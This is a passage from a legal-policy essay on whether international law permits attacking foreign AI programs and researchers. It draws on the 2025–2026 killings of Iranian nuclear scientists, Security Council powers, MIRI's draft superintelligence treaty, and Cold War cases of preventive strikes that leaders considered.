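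According to a footnote, the experts generally regarded civilian scientists as protected, but some wondered whether that could hold in extreme situations, when one person's expertise was "of very exceptional and potentially decisive value" for the outcome of a war. They gave the example of nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War. The footnote does not adopt these doubts as an exception. The document is also nonbinding, and the ICRC presents it as expressing only its own views.

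The United States has not accepted significant parts of the ICRC's guidance on direct participation in hostilities. The 2016 version of the Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* (2015) defines direct participation to include acts that "effectively and substantially contribute" to an enemy's ability to conduct or sustain combat. Buying war bonds does not count, but other support may, depending on factors such as how important the work is to the war effort, how closely it is connected to military operations and whether soldiers traditionally do it.

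The manual quotes a 1989 memorandum by Hays Parks, an American military lawyer. Parks proposed a rule of thumb that if a government exempts someone from military service because her civilian work would help the war effort more, the enemy may be entitled to attack her. He applied this to his own country, writing that more than 900 civilians on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, were lawful targets. The test is easy to state but very broad, since governments have also exempted farmers and miners.

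### The argument over June 2025

Israel's foreign ministry defended the killings in a legal paper reprinted in *JUSTICE* (2026). The ministry divided the scientists into two groups. Some belonged to Iran's armed forces, which made them targets whatever they were working on. Others worked for SPND, and the ministry called them direct participants because they were using "exceptional, necessary expertise" to develop nuclear weapons for use against Israel. It said their work could have a pivotal effect on the outcome of the conflict. This wording closely follows the ICRC footnote, but the ministry treats a doubt that some experts raised as an established rule.

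Israel wrote a paper for the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva. *Operation "Rising Lion" and the Iranian nuclear program and ballistic missiles threat* (2025) describes SPND as subordinate to Iran's defense ministry and accuses its senior experts of working on key technologies for a nuclear explosive device. But working for a defense ministry does not make a civilian a soldier, and Israel did not claim that it does. The paper also describes the experts as a group, whereas an attacker has to know what each person was doing.

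Schmitt, who took part in the ICRC's meetings, leaned towards finding the killings lawful but said he lacked the facts to decide. He thinks the first condition is easy to meet, because merely possessing a nuclear weapon restricts what the other side's forces dare to do. On causation, he would ask whether a person is an integral part of an uninterrupted process of defeating the enemy. The ICRC expressly denied that an uninterrupted chain of events is sufficient, because people can be at the start of such a chain and still be far from the fighting. Schmitt replies that soldiers will lose respect for a rule that protects the people whose work puts soldiers in the most danger, and he would find participation in hard cases.

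Aaron Dumont and Kai Budelmann reach the opposite conclusion in Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* (2025). They accept that Fakhrizadeh may have done his research as a member of the armed forces or a similar body, but could not confirm this for the scientists killed in 2025. They argue that those scientists were civilians, that killing them deliberately was a war crime, and that their deaths could be lawful only as incidental harm from an attack on a military objective. Karnavas's *The Israeli Strike on Iran* quotes Saïd Benarbia of the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organization, also condemning the "deliberate targeting of protected civilians". Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs accused Israel of grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions in the war as a whole.

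Dumont and Budelmann have the stronger case against killing the civilian scientists. Most of the ICRC's experts considered weapons scientists protected from attack, and neither Israel nor Schmitt cites a rule accepted by states that removes civilians' protection because of their exceptional expertise. But Dumont and Budelmann's conclusion does not cover scientists who held military posts.

Israel's defense also depends on its claim that it had already been at war with Iran for years, because civilians cannot take part in hostilities that have not begun. If Israel's first strikes on June 13 started the conflict, the civilian scientists they killed had not been participating in it, however dangerous their work was. Any government that started a war by killing researchers would face the same serious legal problem.

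The 2026 campaign is even harder to defend on Israel's own reasoning, because an argument based on exceptional expertise cannot justify killing everyone who has some expertise. An Israeli security source told Salem and Shalev that the targets ranged "from the knowledge base to the production floor", including people who worked in laboratories. Salem and Shalev report that Israel killed even low-level figures. One man killed in March, Mohammad Reza Kia, had been a doctoral candidate in nuclear engineering until 2017, and little else is known about him.

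### A researcher, an engineer and a director

Suppose State A and State B are now at war, and State A's planners have three names on a list.

The first is a researcher at the company who improves the general model. On the ICRC's view, she is a civilian whose work is at most indirect participation in hostilities. She probably keeps her protection on Schmitt's view as well. He requires that research be done in order to produce or use a weapon, not merely that it contribute to one, and she is working on a general model. On the American view, her position would be weaker if she led a classified project to turn the model into a weapon, because State A could then claim that her expertise was decisive. But that claim would rely on a forecast of what an unfinished model would do, whereas the effects of an atomic bomb are known.

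The second is a civilian engineer who maintains a model that State B's army already uses to choose targets. The ICRC treats work that only maintains an army's capacity as indirect participation, so routine updates and repairs would not make him a target. If he adjusts the model during an operation, or analyzes its output and sends target locations to the crews, he becomes an integral part of that operation and loses his protection until his part in it ends. The ICRC's guidance applies the same rule to computer specialists who control an armed drone, even from far away. State A may not kill him at home afterward just because he is likely to take part again. The American manual rejects what it calls "revolving door" protection for people who go back and forth between fighting and civilian life.

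The third is a colonel who directs the army's AI program. State A may attack her at any time, including when she is asleep or working on a budget, unless she has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Neither a doctorate nor the importance of her program changes this, although State A would have to consider the program's importance before an attack that might also kill civilians.

State A must still follow the other rules on attacks. If it strikes a scientist at home, where many of the Iranian scientists died, it must weigh the expected deaths of civilian relatives and neighbors against the military advantage. The 1977 protocol also forbids killing an enemy by pretending to be a civilian to gain her trust. State A may therefore be allowed to fire a missile at the colonel's car, but not to send an assassin who poses as her civilian driver.

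A killing that obeys these rules may still be unlawful. The Human Rights Committee considers that a state which causes deaths through an act of aggression violates the right to life, and it makes no exception for killings that comply with the law of armed conflict. The Committee's view is not binding, but if it is correct and State A had no right to start the war, killing even the colonel would violate the right to life.

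### Kidnapping, threats and better offers

Kidnapping a scientist instead of killing her would still break many of the same rules. In 1960 Israeli agents seized Adolf Eichmann, an organizer of the Holocaust, in Argentina and took him to Israel for trial. The Security Council asked Israel to make appropriate reparation to Argentina, although its members wanted Eichmann brought to justice. In 1981 the Human Rights Committee found that Uruguay had violated the covenant when its agents abducted a Uruguayan trade unionist, Sergio López Burgos, in Buenos Aires. State A could not claim to be bringing a criminal to trial, because training a model is not a crime.

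A state may not threaten scientists in peacetime either. Such a threat uses the fear of an unlawful killing to make people give up lawful work, and agents who deliver it in State B also violate that state's sovereignty. During a war, the 1977 protocol forbids threats of violence whose main purpose is to spread terror among civilians. Zarka said he thought the killings would make people hesitate to join a future Iranian weapons program. He may well be right, but frightening a scientist's colleagues cannot justify killing her if she was not a lawful target.

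Killing scientists is also unlikely to stop a program. David Lammy, then Britain's foreign secretary, told Parliament in June 2025 that strikes could not destroy knowledge Iran had gained over decades. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat, expected less qualified people to take over and eventually complete the work. SPND survived Fakhrizadeh's death and remained important enough that Israel was still killing its leaders more than five years later. AI researchers may be even easier to replace, because many publish their methods and move between companies.

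State A could hire the chief scientist instead. No general rule of international law prevents State A from offering her a visa, a laboratory and a higher salary, or its companies from recruiting her. Hiring her would deprive State B of her skills just as killing her would, and State A would gain them. Recruitment may fail if she is loyal to her country or if State B will not let her leave. If State A also paid her to copy the model weights before she left, that would be espionage under State B's law.

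Visa bans are lawful too, but they can backfire. Keeping a foreign researcher out of State A's universities and companies may slow the spread of State A's methods, but it gives her a reason to stay in State B and work on the rival model. Governments can combine visa bans with financial sanctions. The United States sanctioned Saber in May 2025, weeks before Israel killed him, and it sanctioned Fouladvand that October.

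## Could the Security Council or a treaty authorize attacks on AI programs?

In the examples so far, State A decided for itself whether to attack. It could instead ask the UN Security Council to authorize force. Governments could also agree on a treaty, before any emergency, that sets out when they may attack an AI program. Researchers at an American institute have drafted such a treaty.

### From a finding to force

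The Council's power to compel states comes from Chapter VII of the Charter. Under Article 39, the Council must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order measures short of force, such as trade sanctions, which every UN member must carry out. If it considers those measures inadequate, it may resort to force. The UN has no army, so in practice the Council authorizes willing governments to use "all necessary means".

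A threat to the peace is a much broader idea than an armed attack, and it does not require anyone to have broken the law or intended harm. In 2014 the Council described the Ebola outbreak in Africa as a threat to international peace and security. The Council could therefore make the same finding about a model that might escape control, even though State A could not claim self-defense against it. But *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, finds that the Council has barely worked out what AI means for Article 39. The Council also lacks regular access to technical experts, so it would have trouble judging State A's evidence.

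The Council can also prohibit conduct that no treaty bans. The NPT does not ban uranium enrichment, yet in 2006 the Council ordered Iran to suspend it. It could similarly order State B to stop its training run. If State B carried on, it would be breaching the Charter, and State A would have a legal complaint it lacked before. State A would still need a further Council decision before it could use force.

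### Resolution 1540 and the Iraq inspections

The Council can make rules for every country. It did so in Resolution 1540 of April 2004, after investigators exposed a Pakistani scientist's network that had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The Council unanimously called the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to the peace. It ordered all states to control exports, secure dangerous materials and outlaw attempts by nonstate actors to get such weapons. Governments report their progress to a committee.

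A similar resolution on AI could require governments to license large training runs, guard model weights and track advanced chips. But it would need a different definition of its target, because Resolution 1540 defines a nonstate actor as one that acts without a state's lawful authority, and State B's company has its government's backing. Resolution 1540 also does not authorize attacks. Britain's ambassador assured other governments at the time that any enforcement action would need a new decision.

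The Council went much further with Iraq, but only after Iraq had invaded Kuwait. It imposed sanctions within days and authorized force in November 1990. In Resolution 687 of April 1991, it made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq had to let the IAEA and a special commission, UNSCOM, inspect its weapons programs and oversee their destruction while the sanctions stayed in place. In November 2002, Resolution 1441 gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply and allowed inspectors to interview Iraqi scientists abroad. Inspectors of an AI program would need similar access to its engineers, since they could learn little from its buildings alone.

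The Iraq resolutions also show how governments can stretch an old authorization. In December 1998, after Iraq had obstructed the inspectors, the United States and Britain bombed it for four days without a new resolution. The bombing halted the Council's inspections for almost four years. In 2003 the two governments argued that Iraq's breaches had revived the authorization of 1990, but many governments and lawyers replied that only the Council could revive it. A resolution on State B would therefore need to specify when the permission to use force expires and who decides whether State B has complied.

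### When the program belongs to a permanent member

A permanent member may veto action against itself. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. China could therefore block a resolution authorizing an attack on a Chinese data center, and the United States could do the same for its own companies or an ally's. The Council could realistically authorize force only against a country that has a dangerous program and that no permanent member would use its veto to protect.

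On September 23, 2026, the Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the ambassadors that the dangers were "real and imminent". Britain and France called for international regulation. But the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that such worries did not justify constraining AI through a new global governance structure (Business Standard, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that every country should be free to choose its AI technology. A government that rejects new regulation is unlikely to let the Council send inspectors to its data centers.

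When a veto blocks the Council, the General Assembly can take up the matter under its 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution and recommend collective measures. These can include force after a breach of the peace, but a training run is not such a breach. The Assembly's recommendations are not binding, and most lawyers doubt that they can legalize an attack that Article 2(4) forbids.

### A treaty that permits attacks

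Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the technology. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt their draft agreement.

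The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². These limits are low enough that a data center with 100,000 chips, like the one in the earlier calculation, would pass the upper one in about seven hours. Nobody could keep computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Article XII lets any party enforce the ban through "Protective Actions."

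| Question | Article XII of the draft | Ordinary law of self-defense and armed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| What justifies action? | Work aimed at superintelligence in breach of the draft's limits, either under way or imminent | An armed attack, or on the wider readings one that is coming |
| How much evidence? | "Credible evidence" | No settled standard; "convincing" in the Nicaragua case |
| What must come first? | Sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans, an appeal to the Security Council or similar steps, except in emergencies and time-sensitive situations | Any peaceful means that would stop the attack |
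| Which means? | Cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, military strikes on hardware, disabling of facilities | Lawful weapons, and no more force than defense requires |
| What about civilians? | Parties minimize harm where practical, "subject to mission requirements" | Attackers may not cause excessive harm, whatever the mission |
| When must it end? | When the coalition certifies that the work has stopped, the owner verifiably gives up or destroys the chips, or the attacker decides that the threat has passed | When defense no longer requires force, or the Security Council has taken the necessary measures |

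The most important change is in the first row. Article XII uses "imminent" to describe the start of forbidden work, whereas the law of self-defense uses it to describe an attack. State A could therefore strike during the training run or even before it. The list of permitted means does not include killing researchers, but it gives only examples. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might explore making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity, for which a researcher would stand trial.

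The attacker must publicly explain its purpose, name the activities and assets it is targeting, and commit to stop under stated conditions. It may delay this statement for security reasons. It may not use the attack to change a government or annex territory. Other parties promise not to retaliate against a proper Protective Action or treat it as aggression. An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, reviews each action afterward. If it finds an action unnecessary or disproportionate, it can order extra monitoring of the attacker, make it give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions against it. But the reviewers would include the two governments most likely to attack. The Council must also approve surprise inspections by consensus, which gives each member close to a veto.

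MIRI's researchers put this in writing, although they note that similar agreements often leave it unsaid, because they think deterrence is central to the agreement and works better when everyone knows the consequences. They add that written conditions may also prevent abuse. They see airstrikes as a last resort that must remain available against leaders who wrongly expect to benefit from superintelligence.

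They cite the Council's Chapter VII powers, UN sanctions on Iran, Stuxnet, the June 2025 strikes on Iran, the inspections in Iraq, and the 1998 bombing there. The Council clearly authorized only the sanctions and the inspections. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also presents the American strike of June 2025 as a precedent. These cases show that powerful states sometimes attack foreign programs, but they don't establish that such attacks are legal.

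The same website has its own version of the draft, If Anyone Builds It's *Article XII*, with the same grounds for action and permitted means. The website version calls the document a treaty and says what parties "shall" do, while the paper calls it an agreement and mostly uses the present tense. Governments sometimes choose softer verbs to show that a text is not legally binding, but the paper's version still reads like a treaty because it has parties, amendments and a withdrawal clause. The website version relies on an international agency (under two different acronyms), while the paper relies on a technical body of the coalition. The website version also makes the Executive Council report its reviews to a conference of all the parties. The paper's Article XII has no such step, which leaves smaller countries with less say over attacks.

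### What a member can consent to

If State B joined the treaty, Article XII would help make some actions against its AI program lawful. The rules on sovereignty and intervention protect State B, so it can waive them. It could agree to inspections, the seizure of undeclared chips, and the use of malware to halt a forbidden training run. If State B then broke the treaty's limits, the breach would also be the prior wrongful act that other parties need to justify a countermeasure.

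Advance consent to missile strikes is much more doubtful. In the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, Britain, Greece and Turkey each reserved the right to act alone to restore the constitutional order of Cyprus. Turkey relied on the treaty when it invaded in 1974. Cyprus denied that the treaty could permit force, and Turkish troops are still on the island. Article XII also lets each party act alone for a limited purpose.

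The African Union offers a more careful model. Its founding treaty gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. The members' leaders must decide together, while Article XII lets a single government decide. They have been reluctant to override a member. In December 2015 the Union's Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi, but Burundi's president threatened to fight it. The leaders decided the next month not to send it without his consent. The UN Charter also requires Security Council authorization for enforcement action by regional organizations, and lawyers disagree about whether the consent members gave in advance by joining the treaty removes that requirement.

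State B might also withdraw its consent. In Armed Activities, the International Court of Justice held that Congo could withdraw its consent to the presence of Ugandan troops at any time, without formalities. Scher and colleagues would instead require a year's notice of withdrawal from their proposed agreement, during which the departing state must give up its chips or make them unusable. The state would remain exposed to Protective Actions after it left. They cite the sanctions on North Korea after it left the NPT, but the Security Council imposed those, not the NPT's other members.

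### Outsiders and the Charter

Suppose State B never joins the treaty. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. Article XII of the draft nevertheless covers nonparties whose work is "in violation" of the draft's limits. State B cannot violate limits it never accepted, and the members' promise not to retaliate does not bind it. State B could still defend itself if State A bombed its data center.

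Under Article 103 of the Charter, members' Charter obligations also prevail over their obligations under any other agreement. Article XII might not strictly conflict with the Charter, because it allows attacks without requiring them, so a party can obey both by not attacking. But the permission then has little effect, because Article 2(4) still forbids the attack. The draft invokes the right of self-defense in Article 51 to try to avoid this problem. Governments can state their opinion of what that right includes, but the members of one treaty cannot widen it against countries that have not joined.

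The most serious risk is to the treaty itself. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when states conclude it. While drafting that rule in the 1960s, the International Law Commission gave a treaty contemplating unlawful force as an example. Article 44 of the convention does not allow the parties to cut out the offending clause and keep the rest. If the ban on force is peremptory and Article XII breaches it, the limits on training and the inspections are therefore void too. Judges might save the treaty by reading Article XII as covering only force that the Charter already allows, but it would then add almost nothing. MIRI's researchers could avoid the danger by leaving force out of the text and referring violations to the Security Council, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. (A threat of force to make State B sign would be a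 separate ground for invalidity.)

### If nearly every country joined

The best defense of the draft is that it could change the law it seems to break. In a 1969 case about the North Sea, the International Court of Justice accepted that a treaty rule can become customary law, and that very widespread participation might be enough if it includes the states most affected. Changing the ban on force would require a new peremptory norm, and support on that scale might even create one. If 185 governments, including China and the United States, declared that building superintelligence threatens everyone's life and justifies a limited attack, an objection from State B would carry much less weight. Their claim would be far more open and general than the ones states made about Iran.

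But a country that builds frontier models is among the states most affected, and a state that consistently objects while a custom is forming is usually not bound by it. It would be bound by a peremptory norm despite its objections, but signatures on a treaty would not be enough to prove that a new one exists. The treaty would also have to be valid before it could produce any custom. Nearly every country belongs to the NPT, and none claims that its membership entitles it to bomb the nuclear arsenal of India, which never joined.

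The draft also needs the same agreement among major powers that would let the Security Council act. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a scenario in which the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain warn the world that they will treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives. Four of the six hold vetoes. If they could also win over France and enough elected members, the Council could impose the limits on every country and authorize force against a holdout without stretching the law of self-defense. The draft's one remaining advantage would be speed, because a single government could act without waiting for a vote, but this is also the feature that makes it easiest to abuse.

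Such agreement looks distant. In *China's maritime playbook for AI*, Browne (2026) sees no prospect of the United States and China reaching anything like an arms control agreement on powerful models, because China would regard it as containment. In September 2026 the two governments discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents, a useful but much more modest step.

### Controlling the technology earlier

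Other proposals would apply the law long before anyone considers an attack. In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, Asaf Lubin, an American law professor, argues that international lawyers concentrate on how wars start and how armies fight, and neglect how governments prepare for war. He divides preparation into weapons development, the positioning of forces and capabilities, intelligence, and training. For some technologies, such as military AI, he thinks a special treaty may be the best answer, but more often he would have lawyers interpret existing rules with preparation in mind. His approach would apply to State B's plans for a military model, and also to State A if it planted malware in State B's data center for later use, since he counts that as preparation for war.

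Koh and Walton (2026) cite the technology companies' own warnings as a reason for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*. Bengio wants governments to license frontier systems. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), UN Secretary-General Guterres asked the Security Council in November 2026 for common baselines for frontier systems, shared methods of verifying risks, and a framework with independent oversight. Völkerrechtsblog has published a case for an AI institution modeled on the IAEA and notes that China formally proposed an AI institution in July 2025.

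An agency of that kind could give the Council a trusted account of what State B is building, which is what the Council lacks most. It could also give State B a chance to correct a breach before anyone threatens it. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December but never authorized force.

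## Does international law restrain great powers from preventive strikes?

No such agency exists for AI, and no international court is likely to hear a case between China and the United States. The ban on force can therefore protect an AI program only if it influences leaders' decisions about whether to attack. Scholars have argued for decades about whether it does.

### Why a powerful state might obey

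Realists think states follow the law when it suits them. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who advised President Kennedy during the Cuban Missile Crisis, told an audience of lawyers in 1963 that "the survival of states is not a matter of law". The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner developed this view more systematically in *The Limits of International Law* (2005), arguing that states comply with a rule because it matches their interests or because a stronger state makes them, and that the rule itself adds little.

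Louis Henkin disagreed in *How Nations Behave* (1968), writing that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law" almost all of the time. In his view, a government that breaks the law loses friends, reputation and support at home. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser in 1962, later wrote that law can rule out some options, justify others, and provide institutions through which governments act. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, adds that military lawyers influence operations and that the public judges an attack partly by whether it seems lawful. After the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020, opponents of further escalation argued mainly that he had posed no imminent threat. Leys concedes that nobody can say how much this argument contributed to the calm that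 followed.

The American political scientist Ian Hurd doubts that law and power are opposites. In *How to Do Things with International Law* (2017), he argues that governments use law to justify what they want to do, so the right of self-defense enables wars as well as limits them. On this view, when a state sends the Security Council a legal justification for an attack, the letter shows that law is useful to that state, but not that law restrained it.

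Henkin's observation is weak evidence about preventive strikes, because most governments never have a reason to bomb a rival's laboratory. Better evidence comes from cases in which leaders seriously considered an attack and left records of their reasoning. Henkin and Chayes would expect legal objections to come up before the decision and change it, while realists would expect leaders to decide based on the likely military and political consequences, regardless of legal advice.

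### The quarantine of Cuba

On October 16, 1962, Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Most of his advisers first favored an air strike. Six days later he announced a naval "quarantine" instead, under which American ships would stop weapons from reaching the island. This was a blockade, but he avoided the word because governments had traditionally regarded a blockade as an act of war.

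Leonard Meeker, Chayes's deputy, had suggested the word "quarantine" and proposed seeking approval from the Organization of American States. The organization voted for the measure on October 23, and the quarantine took effect the next morning. The administration chose not to invoke Article 51. Chayes explained that if placing missiles in Cuba counted as an armed attack, every government could decide for itself when to strike. The Soviet Union could have made the same claim about American missiles in Turkey.

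The legal case was still weak, because regional organizations need the Security Council's authorization for enforcement action and the Council had not given it. American lawyers replied that the organization had only recommended the quarantine and that the Council had not objected. Not all the government's lawyers thought the law ruled out an air strike. In a memorandum that August, the Justice Department had argued that self-defense could justify action against missile bases in Cuba.

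Law therefore shaped the quarantine and helped win the support of Latin American governments, which made the quarantine more attractive than a strike. But Kennedy had other reasons to avoid a strike. The Air Force could not promise to destroy every missile, and his advisers expected the Soviet Union to retaliate, probably against West Berlin. Robert Kennedy also compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor, which was a moral argument more than a legal one. These reasons would have counted against bombing even without the UN Charter. Even Chayes, who had an interest in showing that his office had mattered, did not claim that law had dictated the choice.

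### Arkhipov and the nuclear torpedo

Leys opens with another example from the same crisis. On October 27, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In Leys's account, the senior officer Vasili Arkhipov refused to agree to a launch because he believed that the Americans were not attacking and that firing would therefore not be justified as self-defense.

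The evidence for this is thin. The historian Svetlana Savranskaya, whose 2005 article Leys cites, collected the recollections of Soviet submariners. Vadim Orlov, who was aboard B-59, remembered that its exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo and shouted that war might already have begun. Savitsky then calmed down, spoke with Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Another submarine commander, Ryurik Ketov, doubted Orlov's story. In 1997, Arkhipov described a different danger. He said that after the submarine surfaced, American aircraft fired so close to it that the captain could have mistaken the shots for an attack. Historians also disagree about whether the officers had permission to use the torpedo without an order from Moscow, though Leys treats it as fact that they did.

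On either account, the officers had to work out whether anyone was attacking them. That question matters in the law of self-defense, but also to anyone who doesn't want to start a nuclear war by mistake. Neither man described a discussion of law. Leys's legal explanation is an interpretation of Arkhipov's actions, and fear of nuclear war explains them at least as well.

### Kennedy, Johnson and the Chinese bomb

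American plans against China's nuclear program are a closer parallel to an attack on an AI project, because China had not yet built a weapon. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) reconstruct the debate from declassified documents. Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China would make the world politically "intolerable". William Foster, his arms control director, recalled him wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in his diary that Kennedy's officials discussed an "accidental drop" on them in June 1963. According to Unredacted's *The possibility of an accidental drop on Chinese nuclear facilities* (2014), the government's official documentary history omitted that passage.

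The Joint Chiefs of Staff had considered the options that April, from sabotage and blockades to air raids and a tactical nuclear weapon. They called the open use of force "unrealistic" and warned of retaliation, escalation and the difficulty of justifying an attack to international opinion. Kennedy therefore looked for a partner. In July his envoy, Averell Harriman, tried to interest the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in action against China. Khrushchev replied that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained. In September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, but doubted that planes carrying 300 to 500 men could reach such distant sites without being shot down.

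The fullest analysis came from the State Department after Kennedy's death. In *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action*, Robert Johnson (1964) concluded that a Chinese bomb was not dangerous enough to justify great political damage or military risks. He expected a successful attack to delay China by perhaps four or five years, and doubted that the United States had found every facility. He had good reason for doubt, since American analysts expected a plutonium bomb, but China made its first one with enriched uranium from a plant he had described as incomplete.

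The declassified study never mentions the UN Charter, but it repeatedly discusses how to justify an attack. Robert Johnson assumed that any open attack needed a political case, and he ruled out a mere "power play" as too damaging. He considered building the case through arms control treaties. Even if other countries agreed to economic sanctions against states that sought the bomb, he saw a wide "legal and political gap" between those sanctions and an American attack on a country that had not joined. An agreement on sanctions might even strengthen the presumption against force. Any government that wants to enforce an AI treaty against a country outside it faces the same difficulty.

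On September 15, 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test its bomb than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and he agreed. But they were still willing to discuss joint preventive action with Moscow. A joint attack would have been as unlawful as an American one but would have carried far less risk of Soviet retaliation, so their willingness suggests that legality was not the main obstacle. The coming election and the president's wish to avoid a wider war in Asia also counted against an attack.

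In *Memorandum for the Record*, CIA director John McCone (1964) wrote that Secretary of State Dean Rusk knew of no political action he would take even if he learned the date of the test. But officials were still arguing two days after the decision. A memorandum by Robert Komer of the White House staff, published alongside McCone's, describes a lunch at which Henry Rowen of the Defense Department made the case for attack, which he thought could bring a valuable delay of two to five years. Komer and Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, worried about the precedent. If the United States bombed China's facilities, Egypt might feel free to bomb Israel's, and the Soviet Union might "play similar games".

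That is close to a legal argument, since it rests on what would happen if other governments did the same. It supports Henkin's idea that states have an interest in keeping rules they might need later. Still, the main reasons for restraint were fear of retaliation, poor prospects of lasting success and a low estimate of the danger.

### Moscow's question in 1969

Five years later, the Soviet Union considered, or pretended to consider, the attack on Chinese nuclear sites that Khrushchev had declined to discuss. On March 2, 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed river island, according to CNA, an American defense research organization. The National Security Archive (2001) reports that the fighting led American officials to wonder whether the Soviet Union might attack the nuclear sites.

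That August Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official, William Stearman, how the United States would react to such an attack. According to an account quoted by National Review, he may have been trying to frighten China, testing American reactions to real plans, or both. In September the State Department's second-ranking official, Elliot Richardson, said publicly that the United States would be deeply concerned if the quarrel became a massive breach of international peace and security. The Soviet and Chinese prime ministers met at Beijing's airport a few days later, and border talks began in October.

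Nobody outside Russia has seen enough of the Soviet record to say why the Soviet Union did not attack. China had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and Soviet planners could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon. They also faced a possible ground war along a border thousands of miles long. The ambush might have supported a claim of self-defense at the time, but it could hardly have justified an attack on distant nuclear plants five months later. The published evidence does not suggest that this legal problem mattered to Moscow. Davydov asked how Washington would react, and Richardson used the language of the Charter to convey a political warning.

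### Britain's bases and the war on Iran

An ally's lawyers may have more influence than the attacker's own. Shortly before the war of February 2026, British newspapers reported that Prime Minister Keir Starmer had refused to let American aircraft attack Iran from RAF Fairford in England or Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean. CNN's Brad Lendon repeated the report, based on unnamed government sources, that Starmer thought this could break international law. The United States needs Britain's prior agreement to use either base for military operations, according to The Washington Times (2026).

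Britain had legal grounds for concern about letting the US use its bases. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state that knowingly helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible for that help. The UN's definition of aggression also covers a state that lets another use its territory to attack a third. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) confirms that Britain first refused, and says Starmer's statements suggest that his attorney general may have advised that the attack was unlawful. The government has published only a summary of its legal advice, which deals with the limited permission it later gave.

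Law was probably not Starmer's only reason for denying the U.S. use of key bases. Chatham House's *Starmer’s handling of Trump and Iran reflects public opinion* (2026) describes him as wanting to stay out of the war without ruining his relationship with Trump, and as making gradual concessions. The War Zone's *U.K. Denying U.S. Use Of Key Bases Would Impact Bombers’ Role*, citing The Times of London, links the refusal to a dispute over who should control Diego Garcia. But the legal argument gave Starmer a reason he could defend in public, and British ministers have a formal duty to comply with international law.

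The refusal did not prevent the war, which began on February 28. On March 1 Starmer allowed the United States to use the bases against Iranian missile sites that had fired at countries not previously involved in the conflict, but not against launchers that threatened only Israel or American forces. Chatham House doubts that pilots could make this distinction in the middle of a war, or that Iran could recognize it. British legal advice therefore affected where American bombers could take off and, at least formally, what they could hit, but it appears to have had no effect on Washington's decision to attack.

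Britain had influenced an American operation in a similar way in 1986. Margaret Thatcher let the United States bomb Libya from British bases, but insisted that it justify the attack as self-defense and concentrate on targets linked to terrorism. France and Spain refused to let the aircraft cross their territory, so the crews flew a much longer route around the Iberian Peninsula to carry out the raid.

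### Is the ban on force wearing away?

The Center for International Policy sees the strikes on Iran as part of a pattern. It cites the American attacks on boats in the Caribbean that began in September 2025 and the January 3, 2026 raid on Caracas, in which American forces killed dozens of people and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The center argues that a justification based on a country's future capabilities has no natural limit, so China, Russia and India could use it too.

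Legal advice also seems to carry less weight inside the American government now. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed senior military lawyers and said he didn't want them to be "roadblocks" to a president's orders. In January 2026 Trump told The New York Times, "I don't need international law." Asked whether his administration had to obey it, he said yes, but that it depended on the definition. If government lawyers expect to be dismissed for unwelcome advice, Chayes's explanation of how law restrains governments becomes much less convincing.

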